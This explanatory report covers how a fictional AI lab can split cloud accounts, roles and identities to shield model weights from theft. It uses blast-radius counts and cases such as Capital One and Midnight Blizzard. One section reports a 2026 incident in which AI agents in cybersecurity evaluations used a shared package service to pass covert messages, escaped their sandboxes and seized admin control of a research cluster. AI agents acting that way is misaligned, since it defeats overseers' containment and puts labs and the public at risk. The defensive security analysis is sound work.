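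On Azure, Microsoft recommends quota groups, which let several subscriptions draw on one allowance. A quota is permission to rent machines, though, and doesn't guarantee that any are available. Microsoft also expects some workloads to need several subscriptions because of scaling and service limits. If inference is one of them, each extra subscription holds another copy of the weights.

Where the provider allows it, sharing the chip reservation across accounts is better than running evaluations in the training account whenever it has spare chips. The lab could give evaluation jobs in the training account a separate role that can read only the checkpoints they test, but their code would still run close to the files of any model training there, and a flaw in that code could expose those files.

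### File systems that bypass the account boundary

Training jobs often save checkpoints to a fast shared file system, because writing each one directly to distant storage would delay the run. Such a file system usually has its own file permissions, based for example on the user name on the machine. The cloud's permission system may control only who can connect to the file system.

If the lab connects the same file system to its training and research accounts, researchers may be able to read checkpoints without sending a request to the weights account. The bucket's policy doesn't apply to these reads, and the bucket's log doesn't record them. The training account therefore needs its own file system, which no research machine can reach over the network. A separate program can copy finished checkpoints to the weights account and then delete the local ones, except those the run needs to restart.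 The remaining local checkpoints are as sensitive as the ones in the weights account, so the lab has to include them in its inventory.

This will annoy researchers, who often like to open a checkpoint in a notebook right after a run. They would have to submit a job to the evaluation account instead. The lab can still allow notebook access for small experiments, but this inconvenience is hard to avoid for its best models.

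### Tools that read every account

Security teams want broad visibility, but the wrong permission can give their tools access to the weights. AWS offers auditors two ready-made policies with names that are easy to confuse. According to AWS, ReadOnlyAccess lets its holder read all services and resources, while ViewOnlyAccess limits reading to lists and metadata. An auditor with ReadOnlyAccess in the weights account could download checkpoints unless another policy forbade it. ViewOnlyAccess is enough to check how the account is set up.

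Scanners are harder to restrict because they have to read content. GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, can scan newly uploaded files and the disks of running machines for malware. AWS reads the content, and the security team sees the findings. Companies also run scanners from other vendors in the security tooling account, and these need their own permissions. If the lab lets such a scanner read every bucket, anyone who takes over the scanner can read the weights. The lab should exclude the weights bucket from outside scanners and scan checkpoints for malware inside the evaluation account.

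Some central tools can also change other accounts. From the security tooling account, a user with the right permission can delete a bucket policy in any member account or re-enable that account's root user, its all-powerful original login. AWS intends this for repairing mistakes, such as a policy that locks everyone out. But deleting the weights bucket's policy also removes any deny rules it contains, which is another reason to put the important ones in a resource control policy.

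StackSets, an AWS tool that sets up the same resources in many accounts at once, is riskier still. AWS warns that an account with delegated control of StackSets gets full administrative access to deploy resources in the organization's other accounts. An attacker in the delegated account could start a machine in the weights account under a role that can read checkpoints. The simplest precaution is to use StackSets only from the management account.

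Backups create a similar problem even without an intruder. AWS suggests managing backups for the whole organization from a central backup account, and Microsoft advises customers to copy trained and fine-tuned models to a second region. The lab needs backups because losing all 60 TB of checkpoints would be a disaster. But each backup is another complete copy of the weights, so RAND's warning about a single less secure copy applies to it. The lab should exclude the weights account from the company-wide backup system and keep its backups in a second weights account with the same restrictions.

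## How finely accounts must be split to contain one compromise

If an attacker takes over a scanner that can read every bucket, all 30 of the lab's checkpoints are at risk, however many accounts they are spread across. Adding accounts reduces the damage from a break-in only if the compromised principal (a person or program) can then reach fewer checkpoints. For model weights, the number of checkpoints a principal can reach is the size of its blast radius.

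Blast radius is different from attack surface and likelihood of compromise. The attack surface is everything an attacker could try to break into, such as laptops and internet-facing servers. The likelihood of compromise is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The lab's customer API has a large attack surface because anyone on the internet can send it requests, but its blast radius is zero if it can only pass queries to the model servers. The model build pipeline is much harder to reach, but its blast radius is 30 because it can start jobs that open any checkpoint.

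### Counting the checkpoints within reach

To calculate a blast radius, the lab needs a map of its permissions. *CloudLens* (2024) breaks cloud permissions down into short records, each linking an identity to another identity or to a store of data. One record might link a researcher to a role she can take on, and another might link that role to a bucket it can read. If each record is an arrow, the records form a directed graph, and the researcher's blast radius contains every checkpoint she can reach by following arrows. For a principal $p$ and the set of all checkpoints $C$:

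$$R(p) = \{c \in C : \text{a path leads from } p \text{ to } c\}$$

A map of current read permissions leaves out some of these paths. *CloudLens* keeps a special record of identities that can create new permissions, such as an administrator who can attach a policy to a group. *TAC* (2023) notes that attackers can gain permissions by rewriting policies or assuming a role. A checkpoint is therefore in an administrator's blast radius if she can give herself permission to read it, even if she can't read it now. But an arrow belongs on the map only if a hijacker could follow it alone. Where AWS requires a permission on each side and the use of a key, all three must be in place.

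To draw this map, the lab has to collect the policies of all its accounts and combine them in one graph. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), which covers typical questions from cloud security analysts, points out that trust between accounts extends beyond the account under inspection. The links that matter are therefore among the hardest to see if the lab works one account at a time.

Adding up the blast radii of all 120 researchers gives the number of researcher-checkpoint pairs, meaning cases in which a particular researcher can obtain a particular checkpoint:

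| Arrangement | Researchers with access | Checkpoints each can read | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account with a broad role | 120 | 30 | 3,600 |
| Separate weights account that every researcher can read | 120 | 30 | 3,600 |
| Accounts split by model family | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Split by family, raw access for 10 people per team | 30 | 10 | 300 |

Moving the checkpoints to their own account does nothing to contain a compromise if every researcher gets a cross-account grant to read them. The number of accounts matters only where it changes who holds such grants.

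Designs with the same total can also carry different risks. Ten custodians who can each open all 30 checkpoints make 300 pairs, and so do 30 researchers who can each open 10. Suppose each person has a 1% chance per year of being hijacked, independently of the others. With ten custodians, the chance that at least one is hijacked is about 10% a year, and the attacker then gets all 30 checkpoints. With 30 researchers, the chance is about 26%, but a single hijacking exposes only one family of 10.

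If all 120 researchers have access, the chance of losing at least one checkpoint is about 70%, whether or not the lab splits its accounts by model family. The split only reduces how much an attacker gets. If losing one copy of the best model is nearly as bad as losing all 30 checkpoints, reducing the number of people with access helps more than dividing the checkpoints among them.

Counting also ignores where the checkpoints sit in the organization. *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (Parisel, 2025) proposes a measure of how widely a principal's data permissions are spread. If the lowest container that covers the principal's two most distant permissions is $d$ levels below the tenant, the score is $1/2^{2d+1}$ for read-only permission and twice that for permission to read and write.

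Suppose the lab has one subscription per model family, all in one management group directly under the root. On Parisel's score, a researcher who can read one family gets 1/32, and one who can read two gets 1/8. If the lab moves the subscriptions into separate management groups, the second researcher's score rises to 1/2, although they can open the same files as before. The score also ignores differences inside a subscription, so a researcher who can read one checkpoint in it gets the same score as one who can read ten. The score is useful for spotting grants that cross a boundary the lab cares about, but for weights the lab also needs a plain count of what each researcher can read.

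### The argument for more accounts

The case for splitting accounts more finely depends on five claims:

1. An attacker will sooner or later take over a researcher or a service.
2. The attacker can then use all of the victim's permissions, including those the victim never uses.
3. The victim doesn't need most of those permissions.
4. Separate accounts remove the unneeded permissions and make it harder for them to return.
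5. The added accounts don't create new paths or mistakes that cancel out the benefit.

Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2022), in *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning*, measured unneeded cloud permissions at eight medium-sized companies with between 13 and 150 users each. The graph of links that permissions allowed between users and data was between 1.4 and 29.9 times as dense as the graph of links that users had actually used. Much of the excess arises because administrators give a whole group access to whatever some of its members need, and rarely remove old permissions after people change teams.

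Kazdagli and colleagues then wrote software that sorts users into groups with narrower access while preserving all the access they had used. They simulated an attacker who hijacks one to three random users. At the company with the most users, the attacker reached 86% to 88% fewer datastores than before the regrouping. At the company with the fewest, the reduction was 8% to 22%, because some users still had access to very many datastores.

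They also simulated an attacker who knows all the permissions and picks the most useful victims. This attacker chooses the best-connected users first, so the researchers removed the top 30% of those users from the simulation to see what their software achieved for the rest. Even then, two companies saw almost no improvement, while three saw reductions of 41% to 89%.

These results support narrower permissions more than extra accounts, since the software only changed group membership. They also suggest that the lab should start with any scheduler or administrator that can reach all 30 checkpoints, before turning to a dozen researchers who each have a few permissions too many. Unused access may still be needed later. A researcher may open an old checkpoint once in two years to reproduce a result, and would need some way to request access.

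The claims about what accounts achieve are harder to defend, mainly because of shared services. Suppose the lab splits its checkpoints by family but keeps one job scheduler for all three teams. If jobs run under the scheduler's own role, which can read everything, any researcher can submit a job that opens any checkpoint. The lab is back to 3,600 pairs, even though no researcher has been granted direct access to another team's files. Giving each job a role limited to its team's family brings the count back to 1,200, but someone who takes over the scheduler can still reach all 30 checkpoints.

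Administrators who work across accounts cause the same problem. OpenAI's job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes one team that designs and builds access management to protect model weights, customer data and critical systems in several clouds. Centralizing this work makes sense, because few people do it well and separate teams would make different mistakes. But if four engineers at the fictional lab can change permissions everywhere, they add 120 pairs whether the lab has three accounts or 300. More accounts don't help against a hijacked administrator unless the lab also divides up the administrators or requires a second person to approve their changes.

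Automation can also undo a split. A company with thousands of accounts can't set up each one by hand, so it applies a template. InfoQ's *AWS Details How One Customer Scaled to One Million Lambda Functions* (2026) reports that ProGlove, a maker of wearable devices for industry, gives each customer a dedicated AWS account and relies heavily on AWS's StackSets. If a lab's template contains a role that a central account can take on, the central account gains access to each new account. A correction to the template spreads just as easily, but the lab should still review changes to such templates as carefully as changes to the weights account's own policies.

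Upkeep is a weaker objection to using many accounts than it may seem. Blank's *6,000 AWS accounts, three people, one platform* describes how a very small team at ProGlove runs its accounts, and InfoQ puts the idle cost below one US dollar per account per month. Keeping everything together has drawbacks too. According to AWS, the complexity of securing a flat account structure slowed developers at Pinterest, and the company moved to many accounts with automated tools for creating them.

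ProGlove has an easier problem than the lab, though, because its accounts can follow one pattern and its customers have no reason to read each other's data. The lab's teams do different work and exchange models, so most of the lab's upkeep would be managing permissions between accounts. Four accounts have 12 possible one-way links between them, and 12 accounts have 132. Most of these should stay closed, but someone has to check that they do.

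### Function, family, sensitivity or person

The lab splits its account tree by function, which keeps the programs most exposed to attack away from the files. But each function serves all three families, so an attacker who controls the training account's scheduler can reach every checkpoint that training jobs are allowed to load.

A split by model family limits each researcher to 10 checkpoints, provided the teams work separately. Suppose five people in each team also get raw access to the other two families' checkpoints to compare them with their own. These 15 people add 300 researcher-checkpoint pairs, for a total of 1,500, and hijacking any one person's access exposes all 30 checkpoints. They could probably do most of these comparisons by querying the models, which needs no access to the files.

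Splitting services as well as people by family costs more. The lab would need separate storage, training, evaluation and inference accounts for each family, or 12 accounts instead of four, and idle accelerators would be harder to share. Separate job roles inside a common training account are cheaper, but they don't contain a compromise of the scheduler.

The lab could also split by sensitivity and put its six most capable checkpoints in an account that only ten people can open. If all 120 researchers keep access to the other 24, the number of researcher-checkpoint pairs falls by only 18%, to 2,940. But the number of people who can copy one of the six best checkpoints falls from 120 to ten. When checkpoints differ greatly in value, the lab should count the pairs for the most valuable ones separately.

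The labels are hard to keep up to date. A checkpoint from the middle of a training run can be the lab's best model before anyone has tested it. New checkpoints should therefore start in the strict account and leave it only after an evaluation.

The finest split gives each of the 120 researchers a separate account. If each account can read the same 10 shared checkpoints as before, the total remains 1,200 pairs. If each researcher instead keeps a copy of the one checkpoint she works on, each account's blast radius falls to one checkpoint, but the lab has 120 extra copies that take up 240 TB, and a thief needs only the worst-protected copy. Personal accounts are useful for experiments with small models, where one researcher's mistake shouldn't affect the others, but they are a bad place for valuable weights.

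This lab would probably do best to split accounts by function first, then restrict the most capable checkpoints, and then give each job a role for only the checkpoint it needs. A full set of accounts for one model family makes sense if its model is far more valuable than the others or if its team rarely works with anyone else. Any other extra account is worthwhile only if the lab can name a path on the map that the account would remove.

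### Access that expires

The counts so far assume standing access. Suppose the 30 researchers with raw access each need it for eight hours a week. Standing access keeps their 300 pairs open for all 168 hours of the week, or 50,400 pair-hours. If access opens only when they need it, the total falls to 2,400.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, an internal service that sent each access request to the approvers named in a policy. Policies could be stricter for some resources than for others. Storage with model weights required approval from several parties, and access to sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed it.

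AccessManager also used GPT-4 to suggest specific roles to people who searched for a resource, so that they wouldn't request a broad role out of convenience. People checked the suggestions because the model could propose the wrong role. The suggestions addressed the problem that Kazdagli and colleagues measured, but at the moment someone requests access. The more recent security summary in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still lists multi-party approval for unreleased weights, along with multi-factor authentication and detailed logging.

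Anthropic's two-party control, one of its 2025 security measures, likewise combines a second person's approval with automatic expiry. Anthropic expects it to reduce the chance that compromising any one user account exposes weights. On the map of permissions, the approval requirement removes the arrow from a single researcher to the checkpoint, because someone who hijacks that researcher's account still needs a second person's approval.

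Two-party control also changes how the risks add up when an attacker hijacks several people. In the model used by Kazdagli and colleagues, each additional victim gives the attacker at most the datastores that person could open alone. With two-party control, two people who can open nothing alone may be able to open 10 checkpoints together, so the lab also has to calculate blast radii for pairs of people.

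Hijacking two people is much harder than hijacking one. Suppose each team's ten people can approve one another's requests, and each again has an independent 1% chance per year of being hijacked. The chance that an attacker hijacks two people in the same team within a year is then about 1.3%, compared with a 26% chance of hijacking at least one person with access. In practice the chances aren't independent, since one phishing campaign can catch two colleagues. An attacker who already controls a researcher's laptop can also wait until she gets approval for real work, then use her session. Eight hours is enough to copy a 2 TB checkpoint at about 70 megabytes per second. Expiry helps most against an attacker who holds a stolen session only briefly.

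Anthropic's rule applies to employees, and people can't manually approve every read by a training or inference program. The nearest equivalent for a program is a role that grants access to one checkpoint and expires when the job ends. But the scheduler that issues these roles needs standing permission to do so. After a lab limits people's access, services like the scheduler are therefore likely to have the largest remaining blast radii.

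### Two compromised services

In 2019 an outsider obtained the credentials of a role attached to a misconfigured firewall in the AWS environment of Capital One, an American bank. The role could list and read storage buckets, and the intruder copied data on about 106 million people, mostly credit card customers and applicants. The firewall was there to filter web traffic and didn't need access to that data. Narrowing the role's permissions would have greatly reduced what the intruder could reach. Keeping customer data in a separate account would have done the same, but only if that account's policies didn't grant access to the firewall's role.

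In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, AI agents undergoing cybersecurity evaluations ran in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service it hosted internally. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many research workloads shared one Artifactory credential by design. Agents in separate runs used it to leave each other messages without having to break in. Artifactory could also fetch packages from the internet, so agents that exploited flaws in it gained a way out of their sandboxes. Agents later gained administrator control of a research cluster and access to credentials for other internal systems.

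OpenAI's first repair did not contain the agents. On July 5 and 6, it removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the flaws it knew about and rebuilt the Artifactory service. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. The next day, agents used the rebuilt service to reach the internet and set up another message board. Removing the shared credential had closed one path, but the service still connected the sandboxes to each other and to the outside. After the July 19 alert led it to discover the full incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the sandbox environment.

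OpenAI does not describe how it divided its cloud accounts, and its timeline of the incident lists no theft of its own weights, so the incident is weak evidence about any particular account layout. But it is strong evidence that a shared service can connect environments that look separate, because a review of one sandbox's permissions would have shown only ordinary access to a package store.

For the model family that drove the incident, OpenAI also isolated the checkpoints in restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys. Restricted storage cuts off principals that no longer need the files, and removing the old copies closes paths that bypass the new storage. Replacing the keys shuts out anyone who still has an old one, but doesn't protect a copy that someone has already decrypted.

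By July 23, OpenAI had locked down the corresponding weights and reported that all workloads involving the model family were shut down. It then found another, little-used checkpoint from the same family and shut it down on July 29. A blast radius calculated on July 23 would have missed that checkpoint, even if OpenAI had mapped its permissions carefully.

As part of the wider changes, OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It designed new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also lists tighter control over access to model weights. The work was expensive and delayed frontier research,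 and on August 18 a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments.

The fictional lab can make part of this change before it has an incident by giving its training, evaluation and research accounts a package store each, with separate credentials and no direct internet connection. One reviewed source would send packages to all three stores and accept nothing back, so jobs couldn't use it to exchange data. A tampered package could still reach every account through that source, so the map should show the source with a blast radius of 30.

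## Cross-account roles and service-account impersonation

An attacker who takes over a researcher's session can use her permissions and act as any other identity she can borrow. Cloud administrators routinely set up such borrowing. For example, an administrator creates an identity inside the weights account, gives it permission to read checkpoints, and lets a chosen program elsewhere act as that identity for a limited time. The program needs no password for the weights account, and the administrator can end the arrangement by editing one policy. But someone who borrows one identity can often use it to borrow another, and a few such steps can give a researcher access to files that no policy lets her read directly.

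### Taking on a role on AWS

Suppose the lab runs on AWS and wants its evaluation program to read checkpoints through a role in the weights account called checkpoint-reader. AWS's *AssumeRole* describes the exchange, which goes like this:

1. An administrator of the weights account creates checkpoint-reader with two policies. The trust policy lists who may take on the role. The permissions policy lists what the role may do, in this case read the checkpoints waiting for a test.
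2. An administrator of the evaluation account allows the evaluation program's own role to send an AssumeRole request for checkpoint-reader.
3. The program sends the request. AWS checks the permission in the evaluation account and the trust policy in the weights account, then returns temporary credentials.
4. The program uses those credentials to request files, and AWS treats it as checkpoint-reader until they expire.

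When a program assumes a role in the weights account, AWS checks that both accounts allow it. After that, the program acts as a member of the weights account, where one policy that allows the read is normally enough. A lab that reviews only its bucket policies would therefore miss the main barrier, the role's trust policy.

An AWS role session lasts between 15 minutes and 12 hours, with a default of one hour. If a program uses one role to take on another, AWS limits the new session to an hour. The one-hour limit does little to protect weights, because an attacker who still controls the program can request another session. Even within one session, copying a 2 TB checkpoint requires about 560 megabytes per second, which a large cloud machine can manage.

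Administrators can add conditions to a trust policy, such as requiring multi-factor authentication or an approved network address. AWS's *How to use trust policies with IAM roles* points out that an address condition limits where someone can assume the role, but not where the credentials work afterwards. A thief who copies them from a machine on the approved network can use them anywhere, unless another policy restricts their use.

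### Impersonation on Google Cloud

Google Cloud's term for acting as a service account is impersonation. A service account is a principal, so it can hold roles, but it is also a resource that other principals can have permission to use. Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* describes two roles that an administrator can grant on a service account:

- **Service Account Token Creator** lets its holder request a short-lived token and act as the service account directly.
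- **Service Account User** lets its holder attach the service account to a machine or job, if the holder may also create that machine or job. Code running there then acts as the service account.

Suppose the lab's weights project contains a service account that can read the checkpoints. If the evaluation program has the Token Creator role on that account, it can request a token, which by default lasts at most an hour, and use it to open a checkpoint. A person with the Service Account User role can't request a token, but could start a machine with the account attached and have it copy the same file. When the lab counts who can read the checkpoints, it has to include holders of either role. The AWS counterpart of the Service Account User role is the PassRole permission, which lets a principal hand a role to a machine or service.

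Custom roles can also allow impersonation without making it obvious. According to Google Cloud, permission to sign data on behalf of a service account also lets the holder obtain an access token for it, so an administrator who grants what looks like a minor permission may be letting the holder act as the service account.

### Managed identities and application consent on Azure

A managed identity belongs to an Azure machine or service. A program running there can get a token from Azure without storing a password. If the evaluation and weights subscriptions share a tenant, an administrator can assign the evaluation machine's identity a role on the weights storage, so the program doesn't need to impersonate another identity. However, anyone who can run code on that machine can use its identity, so anyone with permission to manage the machine can also read the checkpoints.

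Access between tenants usually goes through an application. A developer registers the application in its home tenant, and an administrator of another tenant consents to the requested permissions. Entra then creates a local identity for the application in that second tenant, and administrators there can also assign this identity roles on stored data. The application still signs in with credentials managed in its home tenant. Anyone in the home tenant who can add a credential to the application can therefore use its permissions in the second tenant, whose administrators may know nothing about these people.

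### The confused deputy

A company often lets another company's software act in its accounts, which creates a risk even if nobody breaks into either company. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* defines the problem as someone without permission for an action getting a more privileged party to carry it out. The privileged party is the deputy, and it is confused because it doesn't realize whose resources it is using.

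Suppose the lab hires a testing company that evaluates models for many AI developers. The lab creates a role that can read one checkpoint and lets the testing company's account assume it. A rival developer that is also a customer learns or guesses the name of the lab's role, which isn't secret, and enters it in the testing company's system as its own. The testing company's software then assumes the role, loads the lab's checkpoint and sends the results to the rival. AWS allows this because the request is valid and comes from a trusted account.

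An external ID prevents this. The testing company generates a different ID for each customer and includes it whenever it assumes a role for that customer. The lab adds a condition to the role's trust policy that requires the lab's ID, say 12345. If the rival enters the lab's role name, the testing company's software sends the rival's ID, 67890, and AWS refuses the request. The rival can't change the ID because only the testing company controls it.

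Anyone with permission to view the role's trust policy can read the external ID, and the testing company has the IDs of all its customers, so the ID does not work as a password. It stops one customer from misusing an honest testing company's software, but an attacker who takes over the company can send the right ID and open the checkpoint.

AWS's own services can also be confused deputies. The lab's log archive has to let CloudTrail write to its bucket. If the bucket policy names only the CloudTrail service, a stranger who knows the bucket's name can set up a trail in another account and have CloudTrail write misleading logs to the lab's bucket. A source condition in the policy prevents this by requiring that the service be acting on behalf of a particular resource, account, organization or part of an organization.

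The lab can apply such a condition to all its buckets at once through a resource control policy. Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring, found in its *State of Cloud Security* (2026) that only 0.4% of organizations used resource control policies to restrict access by account, organization or network, up from 0.1% in 2025.

### Direct and transitive trust

Direct trust is an explicit grant, such as a trust policy that names the evaluation program's role. Transitive trust results from a chain of grants. For example, a researcher who can change the code that the evaluation program runs can access whatever the program can access, even though no policy in the weights account names her.

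Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for multiple service accounts* describes an officially supported way to chain impersonation. If service account A may impersonate B, and B may impersonate C, A can obtain a token for C in a single request. The token represents only C. B doesn't need permission to read the files that C can read, so an auditor who checks A and B for access to the weights will find none.

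Role chains also make an intruder harder to trace. On AWS, a session can carry a source identity, such as the researcher's email address, which stays the same from one role to the next and appears in the logs. Administrators can require one in a role's trust policy. But if a researcher starts a job that runs under its own role, her source identity doesn't pass to the job. The log in the weights account then shows only the job's role, and investigators have to check the job system to find out who started it.

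When a weights account trusts a role in another account, that account's administrators decide who can take on the role or change its policies, and the weights administrators can't control those decisions. *Secure Cross-Account Access is Tricky. Four Common Dangerous Misconceptions* (2025), published by the identity security vendor Token Security, argues that trusting one principal amounts to trusting its entire account. This slightly overstates the risk, since an intruder who can neither take on the role nor change its policies is still shut out. But the paper's resulting advice, never to let a less secure account into a more sensitive one, seems right for weights. The lab's training account has to read checkpoints, so it needs protection as strict as the weights account's.

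AWS made this mistake in its Account Assessment tool, which scans an organization's accounts from a central hub. AWS told customers to put the hub in any account except the management account. Token Security's *AWS Built a Security Tool. It Introduced a Security Risk* (2025) describes a customer that chose its development account. Roles in that weakly protected account could then assume roles in the production and management accounts.

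The scanning roles could list resources such as buckets, secrets and encryption keys, which would have helped an attacker plan a theft but wouldn't have been enough to carry one out. AWS corrected the instructions in January 2025, nearly seven weeks after Token Security reported the problem. AWS now tells customers to protect the hub account as carefully as the most sensitive account it scans.

### Three reasonable grants that expose the weights

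Suppose the lab hasn't yet split its build pipelines and runs all its builds in one account. Over two years, three administrators each approve one grant:

| Grant | Why it looks reasonable |
|---|---|
| Researchers may start build jobs with their own code | They test and package code many times a day, and their own roles can't open any checkpoint |
| The build job's service account may assume a deployment role in the weights account | After a successful build, the pipeline puts the new version of the model server into service |
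| The deployment role may read the weights bucket | It copies checkpoints to the model servers, and the list of released models changes every month |

An attacker who has taken over a researcher's session can add a few lines to her code and start a build. The job then assumes the deployment role, reads the bucket and copies a checkpoint to any destination the job's network rules allow. All 120 researchers can start builds and the deployment role can read all 30 checkpoints, so the lab is back to 3,600 researcher-checkpoint pairs, even though no policy on the weights account names a researcher.

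The build job is a confused deputy here, but an external ID wouldn't help because the job is supposed to run the researcher's code, and that code can use any ID the job knows.

Removing any of the three grants would break the chain, but researchers need to start builds to do their work, and the deployment role needs access to the bucket to deliver models. The best single change is therefore to the deployment role's trust policy, which should name the role of a separate release job instead of the build job's role. The release job runs only approved code, and researchers can't start or edit it. Builds and releases both continue, but researchers can no longer reach a checkpoint by this path.

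The lab could also break the chain by removing the build job's permission to assume the deployment role. But as long as the trust policy named the build job, a maintainer of the build account could restore that permission with a one-line change. Changing the trust policy instead leaves the decision about access to the people responsible for the weights.

The repair fails if the release job downloads a script that any researcher can edit. The permissions would look correct, but a researcher's code would again run under a role that can be used to reach the weights. Google Cloud warns customers not to run code from less protected sources on machines with a privileged service account, and the same precaution applies on AWS and Azure.

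Software can search for these chains, but it finds only those made of links it recognizes. Google Cloud's lateral movement insights identify service accounts that can impersonate service accounts in other projects. In a Google Cloud version of this example, they should flag the link between the build job and the deployment identity, but not the researchers' right to start the job.

### Common design errors and their repairs

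#### Trusting a whole account

An AWS trust policy can name an entire account by adding the suffix ":root" to the account number. This covers all principals in the account, not just its root user. AWS notes that administrators usually set up cross-account roles this way. As with a bucket policy that names a whole account, the other account's administrators then decide who gets access. Naming a single role instead fixes this. AWS ties the name to that role's internal ID, so if someone deletes the role and creates another with the same name, the new role doesn't inherit the trust.

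The lab should check the role that AWS creates by default in every new member account. According to Hacking the Cloud's *AWS Organizations Defaults*, a reference page on attack techniques, this role has full administrator rights and trusts the whole management account. If the lab created its weights account through AWS Organizations and never changed the role, an intruder in the management account could become an administrator of the weights account in one step. The lab can delete the role after setting up the account, or allow only a single emergency role to assume it.

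Datadog found that 14% of organizations ran virtual machines in their management account in 2026, up from 9% in 2025. An intruder could start from any of those machines.

#### Granting token-creator rights on a whole project

On Google Cloud, an administrator can grant the Token Creator role on one service account or on the project that contains it. A principal with the role on the whole project can impersonate every service account there, including any created later. Someone who was given the project-level role last year to impersonate a harmless reporting program's account may therefore be able to impersonate a newer account that can read checkpoints. Google Cloud advises against granting access to service accounts at the project or folder level, so the lab should grant the role only on the service account that the person or program needs.

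#### Using default service accounts

Some Google Cloud services create a default service account that can have the Editor role, which lets it read and change resources throughout the project. If a researcher starts a virtual machine without choosing a service account, the machine may use this one. Anyone who can log in to the machine then has the same access.

*Introducing stronger default Org Policies for our customers* (De Burgh and Kapoor, 2024) announced that new Google Cloud organizations would no longer automatically give default service accounts the Editor role. The change didn't affect existing organizations. A lab with an older organization can turn on the same rule, but it also has to remove the Editor role from its existing default accounts, because the rule covers only new ones. Each program should then get its own service account with only the permissions it uses.

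Datadog (2024) found that 33% of Google Cloud virtual machines and more than 18% of AWS virtual machines had sensitive permissions to a project. These figures predate most of the effect of Google's new default.

#### Keeping long-lived keys

A long-lived key is a stored secret that works until someone deletes or disables it, so an attacker can still use an old key left in a forgotten script. AWS users, Google service accounts and Entra applications can have such keys, but AWS roles can't. An attacker who copies a key can sign in directly as the identity it belongs to, without first assuming a role or impersonating a service account.

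Datadog's 2026 study covers thousands of organizations that use its products, mostly with data from September 2026. When measuring key age, Datadog counted only identities with at least one active key. To see how automated pipelines sign in, it searched cloud audit logs for activity from GitHub Actions, a widely used service for building and deploying software. In keyless sign-in, a pipeline proves its identity and receives short-lived credentials.

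| Finding by Datadog, 2026 | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure and Entra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities with a key from the past year | 43% | 41% | 66% |
| Identities with a key over three years old | 30% | 29% | About 13% |
| Organizations whose pipelines use only keyless sign-in | 54% | 22% | 5% |
| Organizations whose pipelines use both methods | 22% | 13% | 52% |
| Organizations whose pipelines use only long-lived keys | 24% | 65% | 43% |

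The share of identities with keys over three years old has risen on AWS and Google Cloud since 2024. More pipelines on AWS now sign in without keys, but this evidently doesn't get rid of the old ones. Datadog's customers pay for monitoring and may be more careful than average, and an AI lab may be more or less careful than they are. The study doesn't measure how often companies trust whole accounts or grant token-creator rights on whole projects, so it can't be used to rank the four errors.

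A lab can block new keys across its organization with a service control policy on AWS or an organization policy on Google Cloud. It then has to find the programs that still use old keys, move them to short-lived credentials and delete the keys. Build and release pipelines should come first, because they often have broad permissions and many people can influence the code they run.

### How a test application led into Microsoft's corporate systems

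In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had broken into its corporate email. The US and UK governments attribute the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) describes a chain of identities that began in a tenant meant only for testing:

1. The attackers tried common passwords on a small number of accounts. They made few attempts and sent them through home internet connections to avoid detection. One account in an old test tenant had no multi-factor authentication, and they got in.
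2. From there they found and took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
3. They created more applications, along with a new user account that consented to those applications in the corporate environment.
4. They used the old test application to grant the new ones a role that gives access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.
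5. The new applications signed in to Exchange Online and targeted corporate email accounts.

Microsoft doesn't name the permissions that made the old application so powerful. The security vendor Wiz's *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment* infers that the application could create and change other applications. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Your Microsoft Environment After the Midnight Blizzard Attack* suggests that it could assign permissions or administrator roles. Both are educated guesses, but Microsoft's account establishes that an application in the test tenant could grant access to corporate mailboxes.

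Microsoft's test tenant was separate, but the application's permissions reached from that neglected environment into a sensitive one, which is the most dangerous direction. Microsoft said that its current policies would require multi-factor authentication if the same team set up the tenant today. That would have made the password attack much harder, but an intruder who got in another way would still have found the application. Removing the application's corporate access would have blocked this route however the attackers got in.

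Microsoft advises customers to audit the privileges of all their users and applications, especially those that are unknown or no longer in use. If the fictional lab keeps its weights in a second tenant, it should list every application there that comes from another tenant, and either protect that application's home tenant as strictly as the weights tenant or remove the application.

The lab also needs to know what to revoke after a break-in. Microsoft notes that attackers can keep their access through applications after losing the account they first compromised. Resetting the test account's password would not have removed the applications the attackers had created, the permissions those applications held, or the new user account.

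## The shared identity provider as a common point of failure

A trust policy can name the right people and still let in an intruder who has signed in as one of them. Most companies manage staff sign-ins for all their cloud accounts through one system, the identity provider. Anthropic lists single sign-on among its access controls, along with hardware keys and session timeouts, and in 2024 OpenAI described Microsoft's Entra as the identity foundation of its research infrastructure. Using one provider lets the security team require security keys and shut out people who leave from a single place, but a compromise of that provider can expose all the accounts, even if they share nothing else.

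### How one sign-in opens every account

Single sign-on lets a person sign in once to use many systems. It relies on federation, in which a cloud account accepts signed statements about users from an outside identity provider. These statements are called "assertions" in SAML, an older standard, and "tokens" in the newer OpenID Connect.

Suppose one of the fictional lab's ten custodians wants to open the weights account on AWS:

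1. When the lab set up the account, an administrator stored the identity provider's public key there. That key can check the provider's signatures but can't create them. Creating them takes the matching private key, which stays with the provider.
2. The custodian's browser goes to the provider's sign-in page, where the provider checks her password and security key.
3. The provider writes an assertion containing her name, the roles that go with her groups, the intended recipient and an expiry time a few minutes away. It then signs the assertion.
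4. Her browser passes the assertion to AWS, which checks the signature, the recipient and the time.
5. AWS issues temporary credentials for the custodian role. Her browser also keeps a session with the provider, so the next account opens without another sign-in.

AWS never sees the password or the security key. A valid signature is its only evidence that she signed in properly.

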